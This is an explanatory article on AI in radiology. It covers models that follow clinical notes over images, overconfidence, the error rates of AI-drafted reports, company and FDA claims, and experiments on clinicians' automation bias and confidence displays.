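Even without misleading text, a model can also neglect the image and answer with what is usually true. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested models on unusual anatomy. The models counted five fingers in 74% of cases with extra fingers and two separate kidneys in 96% of cases where the kidneys had fused into one. Larger models did no better, and no change in the instructions closed the gap between typical and unusual cases.

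Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad found something similar when they compared heatmaps from four models with regions that radiologists had marked on thousands of chest X-rays, according to The New Indian Express's *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see*. *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a Russian account of the study, reports that on typical cases the heatmaps were no more accurate than simple templates of where a disease usually appears. Two of the models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma-4B, located disease in a way that clearly depended on the particular image, but only on unusual cases.

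The heatmaps also became less accurate when the researchers removed diagnostic information. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, suggests that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. If so, a heatmap could fall in a plausible place even when the diagnosis came from the text.

Two radiologists who rated heatmaps in a 124-case experiment preferred MedGemma's, although MAIRA-2's overlapped better with the marked regions. The researchers suggest that a broader heatmap helps radiologists see how far a disease extends. A broader heatmap is also harder to prove wrong. The study did not measure how often the models' diagnoses were right. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that the regions highlighted by models' attention overlapped with the right anatomy no better than shifted or random regions did.

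### A patient with "known heart failure"

Suppose a 74-year-old woman arrives at a hospital breathless, and her X-ray request includes the words "known heart failure". The X-ray shows a dense white patch in the lower right lung, a normal-sized heart and no fluid around the lungs. This suggests pneumonia, since heart failure more often causes haziness in both lungs and an enlarged heart. But the model outputs "heart failure, 69%". A doctor who relies on this output might give her a drug to remove fluid and no antibiotic.

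The model could have reached this answer without ignoring the X-ray. Suppose it treats the X-ray as evidence for pneumonia at odds of 4 to 1 and the note as evidence for heart failure at odds of 9 to 1. If the two diagnoses start out equally likely, the combined odds are 9 to 4 for heart failure, a probability of 69%. The mistake is giving the note too much weight, because people with long-standing heart failure also get pneumonia, and she could even have both. If the note deserves odds of only 2 to 1, the combined odds are 4 to 2 for pneumonia, a probability of 67%. A vision-language model doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but it can answer as if it did.

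The doctor would see the same "heart failure, 69%" if the model had mistaken the patch for fluid. Running the model again without the note would help distinguish this error from one in which the note outweighed the X-ray. If the answer changes to pneumonia, the note outweighed the X-ray, but if it remains heart failure, the model probably misread the X-ray. A change does not prove the first answer was wrong, though, because a note about fever or a cough should affect the diagnosis.

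To catch the error, the doctor would need a display along these lines:

| Source | Suggested diagnosis | Evidence to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X-ray alone | Pneumonia | Dense patch in lower right lung; normal heart size |
| Note alone | Heart failure | "Known heart failure", with no test from this visit |
| Combined answer | Heart failure | Follows the note and conflicts with the X-ray |

The doctor could then look for the patch and check whether anything from today supports heart failure. A confidence score or a heatmap would be much less useful. Heatmap colour over the lower right lung would fit either diagnosis, and the doctor couldn't tell from a score of 69% that the inputs conflict.

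### Showing people the separate answers

Mishra and colleagues tested a display of this kind in an experiment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, published in November 2026. The 240 participants were adults in Germany and Austria with experience buying or evaluating used cars, not clinicians, and the researchers excluded professional dealers. Each participant judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, using photographs, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1. Three independent car experts had decided the right answers.

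The researchers ran GPT-5.1 three times for each car, once with the photographs, once with the technical details and once with both. Half of the participants saw only the combined answer, and the other half saw all three. Some participants in each half also received written explanations. The combined answer was right for 75% of the cars whether the separate answers agreed or conflicted, so participants could not use agreement to judge whether the advice was right.

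| | Combined answer only | Separate answers also shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs agreed: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Inputs agreed: overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Inputs conflicted: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Inputs conflicted: overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Visible agreement made participants follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, but seeing a conflict had almost no effect, even though it should have been the useful warning.

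When the inputs agreed, the display still raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, because the AI's advice was right three times as often as it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, the benefit would disappear once that AI was right less than about 58% of the time. Across all the cars, the display's 2.2-point improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant.

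Written explanations raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, mainly because participants followed correct advice more often. The explanations did not significantly change how often participants overrode wrong advice. Even with explanations and separate answers, participants were right only 66.9% of the time and would have done better by always following the AI.

The experiment may understate how well people use agreement between answers. In ordinary life, two sources that agree often deserve more trust, but the researchers deliberately removed that connection. Participants also never learned whether their answers were right, so they could not discover what agreement or conflict meant. On the other hand, the two answers came from the same model and could share its mistakes, which would also be true of many medical products.

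Participants' lack of response to conflicting answers is more relevant to the woman with pneumonia. Mishra and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known what the conflict meant, since each explanation covered only one input. They propose showing the separate answers only when those answers conflict, and explaining the conflict. The last row in the display above is based on this proposal, which the experiment did not test.

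Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians asked for evidence from each input, but they knew of no previous experiment that had tested such a display on people deciding whether to follow combined advice. A radiologist may respond to a conflict between inputs differently from a car buyer, especially if the radiologist can see the patch on the X-ray. The Karlsruhe results are a reason to test these displays on clinicians before assuming that the displays are a safeguard.

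### Model confidence and RadLE 2.0

If a model's confidence reliably fell when the model was likely to be wrong, it would be a simpler warning than a breakdown of the model's inputs. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence are right. Lotfinia and colleagues found an average gap of 25 to 51 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in the language systems. Even when the systems were wrong, their average confidence was between 81% and 98%.

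High confidence also did not mean that a model had used the relevant part of the X-ray. Qwen3-VL-32B's average confidence was 82% for correct answers that changed when the marked region was hidden, and 94% for correct answers that stayed the same. The difference may be partly because obvious disease is also visible outside the marked region. But a clinician should not take 94% confidence to mean that the model has found the abnormality.

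Training can improve calibration. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a model trained to rate its confidence in each sentence of a chest X-ray report. Before training, sentences with the top rating of 10 were factually correct 44.7% of the time, barely above the 42.6% for all sentences rated 6 or higher. After training, the figures were 64.2% and 47.1%. The ratings became more informative, but only 53 sentences received a 10 after training, and more than a third of those were wrong.

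RadLE 2.0 (Radiology's Last Exam), from Ashoka University in India, tests whether models decline to answer when they should. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the benchmark gave 200 cases to 16 models and compared the models with a panel of radiologists. Each answer comes with a confidence rating from 0 to 4. A confident right answer earns full marks, a confident wrong one loses the same number of marks, and "I don't know" scores zero.

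The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. Suppose a model always answers with full confidence and is right in 120 cases. It gains 1,200 points, loses 800 and finishes with 400. If it instead answered "I don't know" in 50 of the 80 cases it gets wrong, it would score 900 with the same number of correct diagnoses.

The radiologists scored 988.7 on a measure that took confidence into account, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro gave the most correct answers of any model and came close to the radiologists on accuracy alone. Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at recognising which cases to hand to a human. Open models and those built for medicine answered nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

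Models' accuracy on the original version of the test had risen quickly. When the test came out in September 2025, the best model got about 30% right and radiologists got 83%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45% for trainees. The test deliberately used complex cases, so these percentages don't apply to routine work. The RadLE 2.0 results include Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro but not the models that Anthropic and OpenAI have released since. The laboratory plans to keep adding models.

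## Studies of AI-drafted radiology reports

Radiologists often start a report from a template of normal sentences, such as "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lung), and change the ones that don't fit the image. An AI draft replaces the template with text a model has written about the particular patient. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago that puts a draft in the radiologists' usual reporting software within seconds of the X-ray. The radiologists then correct it much as a senior radiologist corrects a trainee's report.

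### How a draft changes the reading

The sentence "no pleural effusion" can appear in both a template and an AI draft. In a template it carries no information about the patient, because it was there before anyone took the X-ray. In a draft it is the model's finding, and it is usually right, so the radiologist has some reason to read past it. If the model has missed a small effusion, the wrong sentence looks just like the correct ones around it. Radiologists can also keep the sentence without doing anything, whereas the Singapore software required them to accept or reject every tag.

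Suppose an X-ray shows a moderate effusion on the left that has grown since last week. A draft could contain any of these errors:

| Error | Draft text | What the radiologist must do to catch it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed finding | "No pleural effusion" | Search the image without a prompt |
| Invented finding | "Moderate left effusion and small left pneumothorax" | Look for the pneumothorax and rule it out |
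| Wrong side | "Moderate right effusion" | Check the side against the image |
| Wrong severity | "Small left effusion" | Judge the amount independently |
| Wrong comparison | "Moderate left effusion, unchanged" | Open last week's X-ray |

A wrong comparison with an earlier image is easy to miss in an AI-drafted report because the sentence fits the current image. Radiologists can check the current image for an invented finding, but a faint shadow may seem to confirm it.

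In a study by Shen and colleagues (2026), residents proofreading emergency radiology reports caught no more than half of the critical omissions, which is some evidence that people are poor at noticing omissions. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that can't view images, caught all of them, so they must have been detectable from the text alone. These reports were not AI drafts, but a finding that is absent from the whole draft should be even harder to notice, because only the image reveals it.

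A simple count of errors can make a draft report look more dangerous than it is, because some errors aren't clinically significant. For *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted errors in reports on chest and abdominal scans, intending each one to be clinically significant. Four radiologists logged 1,582 errors. Of these, 57% were invented findings, and the radiologists judged 71% of those insignificant. Omissions made up 9% of the errors, and wrong severity, location and comparison each made up 2% to 6%. These shares mostly reflect what the researchers planted, so they don't show how often each type occurs in real drafts.

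### How often the drafts are wrong

In *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested MAIRA-X, a model they developed at Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. Nine radiologists rated the original reports and the AI drafts for 600 chest X-rays without knowing which was which.

| Share of reports with | Original reports | AI drafts |
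| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| At least one omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| At least one wrong sentence | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| No changes needed | 84.5% | 79.4% |

Sharma and colleagues call the rates of critical errors comparable, although the difference was statistically significant. The drafts fell furthest behind on omissions, which are probably the hardest errors for a radiologist to catch when editing. Half of the X-rays came from a set with extra cases of rare or unusually placed tubes and catheters, so both error rates may be higher than in routine work.

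Drafts from other models vary much more. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared five models with radiologists on X-rays from 478 emergency patients in Seoul (*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*). Three chest radiologists rated every report without being told its source. They found an unacceptable and clinically significant miss in 5.3% of their ratings of AIRead, a model from the Korean company Soombit.ai. The rate was 13.9% for the radiologists' reports and ranged from 16.8% to 43.0% for the four openly available models.

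AIRead's lead over the radiologists is impressive, but one of the five researchers works for Soombit.ai. The original reports were also very short, with a median of five words, and residents wrote many of them. Someone writing a short report can leave out things they saw but thought unimportant, and the raters may have counted some of these omissions as misses.

In the same experiment, clear writing was a poor guide to accuracy. The writing of Lingshu, the model with the 43.0% rate, was judged clear in 88.0% of ratings, compared with 78.1% for the radiologists. In one case, Lingshu missed a large pneumothorax in a 26-year-old man. MedVersa found the pneumothorax but also mentioned communication with a physician, which an X-ray cannot show.

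Lim and colleagues counted a statement as a hallucination only if it gave information that nobody could get from a single front-view X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier scan. Raters found a hallucination in 0.3% of their ratings of AIRead's drafts, compared with 5.4% to 17.4% for the other models. Reporting a pneumothorax in a healthy lung would not have counted, so the 0.3% does not measure how often AIRead invented findings.

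Training a model on local patients can reduce omissions without eliminating them. SimonMed (2026), a US imaging company, reports that a drafting model found 62.6% of lung nodules on its chest X-rays before such training and 80.8% afterwards, though specificity fell slightly. The radiologist would still have to find about one nodule in five without help from the draft.

### What happens when radiologists edit drafts

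*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) is a review of 101 studies published up to May 2026. Clinicians worked with AI text while drafting reports in only 15 of them. The reviewers judged none of the 101 studies to be at low risk of bias.

The Northwestern study is the most realistic, because radiologists used the drafts for real patients. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues compared 11,980 X-ray reports written with a draft to 11,980 that the same radiologists had written earlier without one. Average reporting time fell from 189 to 160 seconds, while a control group of radiologists without the drafts showed no change. The study did not assign drafts at random, so radiologists may have used them more often on X-rays where they expected a draft to help. Samir Abboud, one of the researchers, told Mint in *Hospitals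 are a proving ground for what AI can do* that his own time had fallen from 75 seconds at best to about 45.

Other studies found anything from a large saving to a loss:

- In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, one radiologist's average writing time fell from 72 to 52 seconds, while another's rose from 134 to 147. The average across three radiologists fell from 114 to 105 seconds, which could be due to chance.
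- In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), the average time radiologists reported for a CT scan halved, from 26 minutes to 13. They also reported that they had missed nothing in their own reading, but the researchers had not yet evaluated accuracy or safety.
- In an experiment that Huang, Zhu and Ni describe, AI drafts of a report's conclusion took 18 seconds to edit, compared with 12 for the radiologist baseline.

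Faster reporting helps only if the signed reports stay as good. At Northwestern, colleagues reviewed 800 reports and found no difference in accuracy between those written with and without AI drafts. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of those written without them. These results are reassuring about large harms but are weak evidence about rare ones, because a mistake is corrected only if somebody notices it.

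AI drafts may improve the work of less experienced radiologists. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists reported on each patient's X-ray, one with an AI draft and one without. Reports written with drafts scored 4.36 for quality, compared with 4.12 for those written without. A senior radiologist revised the reports before anyone used them, a safeguard that many departments could not provide for every X-ray. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes another study, in which drafts cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and raised sensitivity for a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest) from 84.3% to 90.8%. That study's corresponding author worked for the AI model's developer.

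None of these results shows how many of a draft's errors radiologists correct. The Northwestern researchers measured how much radiologists edited the drafts. For a typical chest X-ray, radiologists made about three word changes for every ten words in the draft, and for other X-rays about six. But the count includes rewording for style as well as changes to a finding, such as replacing "no" with "small", so a high count doesn't prove that they checked the draft carefully.

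At Northwestern, radiologists' final reports contained 33 unexpected cases of pneumothorax that needed urgent attention, and a system that screened the AI drafts had flagged 24 of them. In eight of the other nine, radiologists described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, whereas the drafts ruled out a significant one. Only some radiologists had access to the drafts, so these differences are not necessarily corrections. The 33 cases also exclude any that both the draft and the radiologist missed.

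A better method is to plant errors in drafts and count how many remain in the signed reports. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a small experiment that planted errors but did not count how many remained. Three readers reported 20 chest CT scans, some from a template and some from simulated drafts, and the drafts for half of the cases contained one to three planted errors. Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with a draft. Signed reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with drafts and 0.38 with the template, a difference that could be due to chance.

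Acosta and colleagues don't report how many planted errors the readers corrected. The 30 reports written from drafts contained about eight clinically significant errors. If about half of those drafts had planted errors, the readers probably corrected a fair number, though some planted errors may have been too minor to count. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, right or wrong, so an invented finding stood out while an omission looked like ordinary template text. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which sells reporting software.

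Radiologists may also change how they check AI drafts with practice. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes an experiment by Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues in which five radiologists used AI drafts for 756 chest X-rays. The share of drafts they approved without revision rose considerably over time. The radiologists may have learned that the drafts were usually right, or started checking less, and the approval rate alone can't show which. Hong and colleagues want further research on how this growing confidence affects diagnosis.

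### What the companies report

Mosaic Clinical Technologies announced the largest set of results in November 2026. Its models drafted reports for 237,905 CT and X-ray examinations that radiologists had already reported without AI. Panels of radiologists then reviewed a random subset of cases in which the draft, the original report or both contained one of 50 conditions, without knowing the source of each finding. Mosaic's main result is an average "enhanced detection" rate of about 40%.

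Enhanced detection measures the confirmed findings that were in the AI draft but not in the original report. It appears to be a percentage of the findings in the original reports, since it reached 109.6% for one condition. If so, the rate of 46.5% for pneumothorax on chest X-rays means that for every 100 confirmed cases in the original reports, the drafts contained about 46 that those reports had missed.

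The enhanced detection rate does not account for cases the model missed. Suppose one model finds 95 of the radiologists' 100 cases plus 46 new ones, and another finds 50 of the 100 plus the same 46. Both have a rate of 46%, but radiologists who edit the second model's drafts must find 50 cases without help. False findings don't affect the rate either, and the panels never reviewed cases that both the model and the original radiologist missed.

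Mosaic did report overall error rates separately. On X-rays of the abdomen, bones and joints, 3.7% of drafts had a clinically significant error, compared with 6.5% of the original reports. That is a comparison between a model working alone and radiologists working alone. For radiologists who edit the drafts, the calculation is roughly

errors in signed reports = draft errors left uncorrected + new errors introduced by editing

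Out of 1,000 drafts, 37 would have a significant error. If radiologists corrected 80% of these, about 7 would remain, and if they corrected 20%, about 30 would. Even with no corrections, the signed reports would have fewer errors than the original 65, as long as editing added fewer than 28 new ones. Mosaic's figures are therefore a good sign for the drafts, but they don't measure how well radiologists catch the mistakes. Even with fewer errors overall, some patients could be worse off, because a radiologist who would have found their disease alone might miss it because the draft did.

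Mosaic also reports that radiologists were 27% more efficient on CT and 31% more efficient on X-rays than in their own earlier work. These figures cover only radiologists who had read at least 50 drafts, so they may leave out people who tried the tool and disliked it. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) gives an earlier company figure of 18% for chest X-rays. Mosaic says it monitors how often radiologists keep or change drafted findings. Combined with expert review of the images, those records could show how many errors get through, but the announcement contains no such figures.

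Aidoc's evaluation of its drafting product, First Read, comes closer to the right comparison because clinicians used the drafts. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the evaluation covered more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays, and that clinically significant discrepancies fell by 45% on CT and 31% on X-rays. These are relative reductions, so a 45% fall could mean a drop from 10% of reports to 5.5%, or from 2% to 1.1%. The reductions also combine the benefit of good drafts with any harm from bad ones, so they don't show how often clinicians corrected First Read's errors.

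Drafts reduced reporting time by 49% in Harrison.ai's pilot study, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*. In a separate internal test, the drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. The drafts also missed the other 37%, so they would not have prompted a radiologist to look for them.

### Regulatory status

The FDA granted breakthrough device designation to a chest X-ray model from Cognita, Mosaic's AI laboratory, in March 2026, to Aidoc's First Read in June and to Harrison.ai's drafting software in November. The designation speeds up the FDA's review and gives the company priority access to the agency, but does not allow the company to market the product. Harrison.ai notes that only 16% of devices with the designation have received marketing authorisation. In their November announcements, Mosaic and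 Harrison.ai still described their drafting models as investigational.

According to Aidoc (2026), First Read's designation covers only four life-threatening findings on chest X-rays, and the product was still investigational in June. Aidoc also lists automation bias among the known risks of AI-drafted reports.

South Korea has approved AIRead-CXR, Soombit.ai's product for drafting chest X-ray reports. AI drafting is still investigational in the US, but Mosaic's models had drafted reports for nearly 8 million examinations there by 22 October 2026 and were adding more than 37,000 a day.

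## Experiments on workflow, warnings and confidence displays

Researchers have also tried to reduce over-reliance without changing the AI's answers, by altering when clinicians see its advice or by warning them that it may be wrong. Making clinicians agree with an AI less often is fairly easy, but it helps patients only if clinicians reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting too much of the right advice. Experiments therefore need to count rejections of wrong and right advice separately, but few have done so.

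### Diagnosing before seeing the AI

A clinician who makes a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can't simply copy it, but may be inclined to defend their own. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, with eight radiologists and prostate MRI scans. In the first round, each radiologist diagnosed 75 patients, saw the AI's yes-or-no answer and its outline of any suspected cancer, and then gave a final answer. Biopsy results served as the correct answers.

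The radiologists initially disagreed with the AI in 181 of 600 readings and switched to its answer in 37. The AI was right in 109 of these disagreements, but the radiologists accepted its answer in only 29 of those, a relative AI reliance of 0.27. They kept their own answer in 64 of the 72 disagreements where they were right, a relative self-reliance of 0.89.

The second round came at least 30 days later. Each radiologist first saw their own accuracy from the first round, the AI's accuracy and their accuracy with the AI's help, and had to answer a question about these figures. They then read 100 scans, half of them repeats, with the AI's answer on screen from the start.

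| | Own diagnosis first | Past results, then AI at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer matched the AI's | 75.5% | 78.4% |
| Followed right advice | 80.0% | 81.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 34.8% | 31.8% |
| Radiologists' accuracy with AI | 66.2% | 69.6% |
| AI's own accuracy | 69.3% | 76.0% |

The radiologists agreed with the AI slightly more often in the second round but caught slightly fewer of its errors. Their accuracy rose, but the AI was also more accurate on the second set of scans. On the 50 scans that appeared in both rounds, they scored 65.7% in the first round and 64.7% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. They scored 62.5% without AI, and the AI alone scored 70.0%. Because Chen and colleagues introduced the feedback and the new reading order together, one could have helped while the other did harm. But in the Milan mammography experiment,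 reading order made little difference.

Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's output can't expose an error that both make. In the first prostate round, the radiologists' initial answer matched a wrong answer from the AI in 112 readings, and they corrected none of these. Agreement may even make such errors harder to correct. When the residents studied by Cîrlig and colleagues saw AI output after their own reading, their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, usually upward, and they changed the category they had assigned about half as often.

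In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, residents read children's X-rays for fractures, then looked again with AI. The AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and abandon a right one in 1.5%. The number of fractures they missed fell from 129 to 100. This is a good result for AI as a second opinion, but the study had no group that saw the AI's results first, so it doesn't show that the improvement came from reading the X-rays before seeing them.

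### Making clinicians stop and think

Reading first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person reason about the decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, diagnostic time-outs and having to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting one. It describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which asking people why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Stricter versions of these steps improved decisions but made the software less pleasant to use.

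The benefit may not carry over to clinical decisions. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most.

The same paper cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. This suggests that forcing functions may not work well in image reading. A radiologist can quickly answer "why might this be wrong?" about a marked nodule, but answering it properly for a mammogram that the AI has cleared requires searching the whole image again.

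### Training and traffic lights

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician, and about 70% chose to consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Physicians whose advice contained planted errors scored 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning than those whose advice had none.

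The course therefore did not fully protect physicians from bad advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped. It also had no group working without AI, so some of the 14 points may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a later trial in Pakistan, added a warning designed as a behavioural nudge, a cue that steers people without restricting their choices. It randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI to see ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases with or without the nudge. The advice on three of the cases contained serious planted errors. The cases consisted of symptoms, medical history, examination findings and laboratory results, with no images.

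The nudge combined a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests with a percentage and a coloured light for each piece of advice. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the advice, and the average set the colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only at 100%.

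Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is better evidence than most countermeasures have, because the warning was randomly assigned. But the score included the quality of the alternative diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. It also appears to cover all six cases together, so the physicians may have caught more of the planted errors, or they may have reasoned more carefully about every case.

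Planted errors may also make the light look more reliable than it would be in practice. ChatGPT did not make these mistakes, so other models had a good chance of detecting them. If a misleading case leads ChatGPT to misdiagnose a patient, the other models may make the same mistake and turn the light orange or green. In radiology, the rating models would also have to judge the image, and the language systems tested by Lotfinia and colleagues were very confident even when they misread X-rays.

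### What a stated 90% means

Many systems display their own confidence instead of a rating from other models. A stated confidence of 90% is calibrated if nine out of ten answers given with that confidence are right. *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy* measures calibration with expected calibration error. This metric groups answers into confidence bands, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

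Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and another 100 with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 points and zero, so the calibration error, which is their average, is 5 points. This average understates the gap for the high-confidence answers, which clinicians are least likely to check.

Even perfect calibration may not help clinicians catch errors. A model that is right 90% of the time and assigns 90% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but clinicians can't tell from its confidence scores which 10% of answers are wrong. For the scores to help with that, they must also be lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

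*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight openly available models could tell if single brain MRI images showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and found that the models' stated confidence was often a poor guide to whether they were right. Gemma-4-12B's confidence depended on which answer it gave, not on whether it was correct. Its confidence averaged 96.9% when it correctly reported an abnormality and 97.0% when it wrongly reported one. When it reported no abnormality, the average was 90.5%, whether it was right or wrong. MedGemma-4B's average confidence was 95% even though it missed more than half of the lesions.

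### Showing confidence to clinicians

An AI that displays low confidence can make clinicians more cautious without making them more accurate. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), participants making breast cancer diagnoses trusted the AI less, agreed with it less often and took longer when it displayed low confidence, but their diagnostic performance did not change significantly. Displaying high confidence had no significant effect on trust, agreement or the time taken.

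Two small experiments leave the same doubt about error detection:

- In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw an AI's classification of blood cells together with an uncertainty score. They still agreed with its wrong answers in 12 of 30 responses. The experiment had no comparison without the score, so the score may have prevented some errors.
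- In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on MRI scans. With uncertainty information, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. This could mean that they knew where to look, or that they checked less.

A mammography system presented at the Radiological Society of North America's conference in December 2026 gives radiologists an instruction instead of a percentage. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes the system's three zones. A positive AI result is reliable in the rule-in zone, and a negative result is reliable in the rule-out zone. In the uncertain zone, the software suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

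| | Sensitivity | Negative answers that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading without AI | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with three zones | 95% | 94.6% |

Readers apparently used the system, since the results are compared with unassisted reading and Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, called for larger reader studies. Hall doesn't say how many readers took part. A summary above the article puts the sensitivity at 93%. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly between the arrangements.

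The improvement in sensitivity is very large but hard to interpret. A third of the negative answers without AI were wrong, so the test set must have contained far more cancer than ordinary screening does. If readers found 61.7% of the cancers in the uncertain zone, as they did overall without AI, and every cancer outside it, they could reach 95% sensitivity only if the zone held at most about 13% of the cancers. The system may be that good at recognising which cases it can judge reliably, but a larger test should report results for each zone, including how often readers missed a cancer that the AI had confidently ruled out.

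### An AI that critiques the clinician's reasoning

An assistant can compare its reasoning with the clinician's instead of giving a confidence level. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4 to do this. The clinician and the model each produced diagnoses and next steps. The model then wrote a synthesis showing who had suggested each diagnosis, where they disagreed and what evidence supported or contradicted each option. Clinicians could question the model before giving a final answer.

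The 70 clinicians worked on written cases without images. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first, using only conventional resources such as medical references and web searches, scored 75% initially and 82% after seeing the analysis. The overall difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant, but clinicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

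Among clinicians who answered first, the AI raised the score for those decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The trial included no planted errors and did not score responses to right and wrong advice separately. It is therefore good evidence that the AI helped on these cases, but not that clinicians became better at spotting its mistakes.

Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the gain, because an earlier trial with the same cases had found no significant benefit from ordinary ChatGPT. But the clinicians in the new trial had more experience with such tools (8% were first-time users, compared with 32% in the earlier trial), and no group used the AI without the synthesis. The synthesis was optional for the group that saw the AI first, and that group did at least as well, so simply seeing the model's analysis may account for much of the gain.

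The trial also found that the AI could anchor on the clinician's diagnoses, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. In a sample of cases where the clinician answered first, the model's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that this kind of influence can be helpful or harmful. Developers could keep the two opinions independent by running the model before it receives the clinician's answer and hiding the result until the clinician has finished.

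### Referring only the uncertain cases

In selective referral, the AI decides the cases where its confidence is high and refers the rest to a clinician. Because no clinician reads the cases the AI decides, clinicians can't over-rely on it in those cases, but they also can't correct its mistakes.

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a test by Sarah Verboom and colleagues on 41,469 past mammography examinations from the Netherlands. Their AI produced a probability of cancer and a separate measure of uncertainty. If the uncertainty was above a threshold, two radiologists read the examination as usual. Otherwise the probability alone determined whether to recall the woman. The best measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region. For a probability p, entropy is

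−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 1 when p is 50% and about 0.29 when p is 5% or 95%. The AI is therefore most uncertain when it considers cancer and no cancer equally likely.

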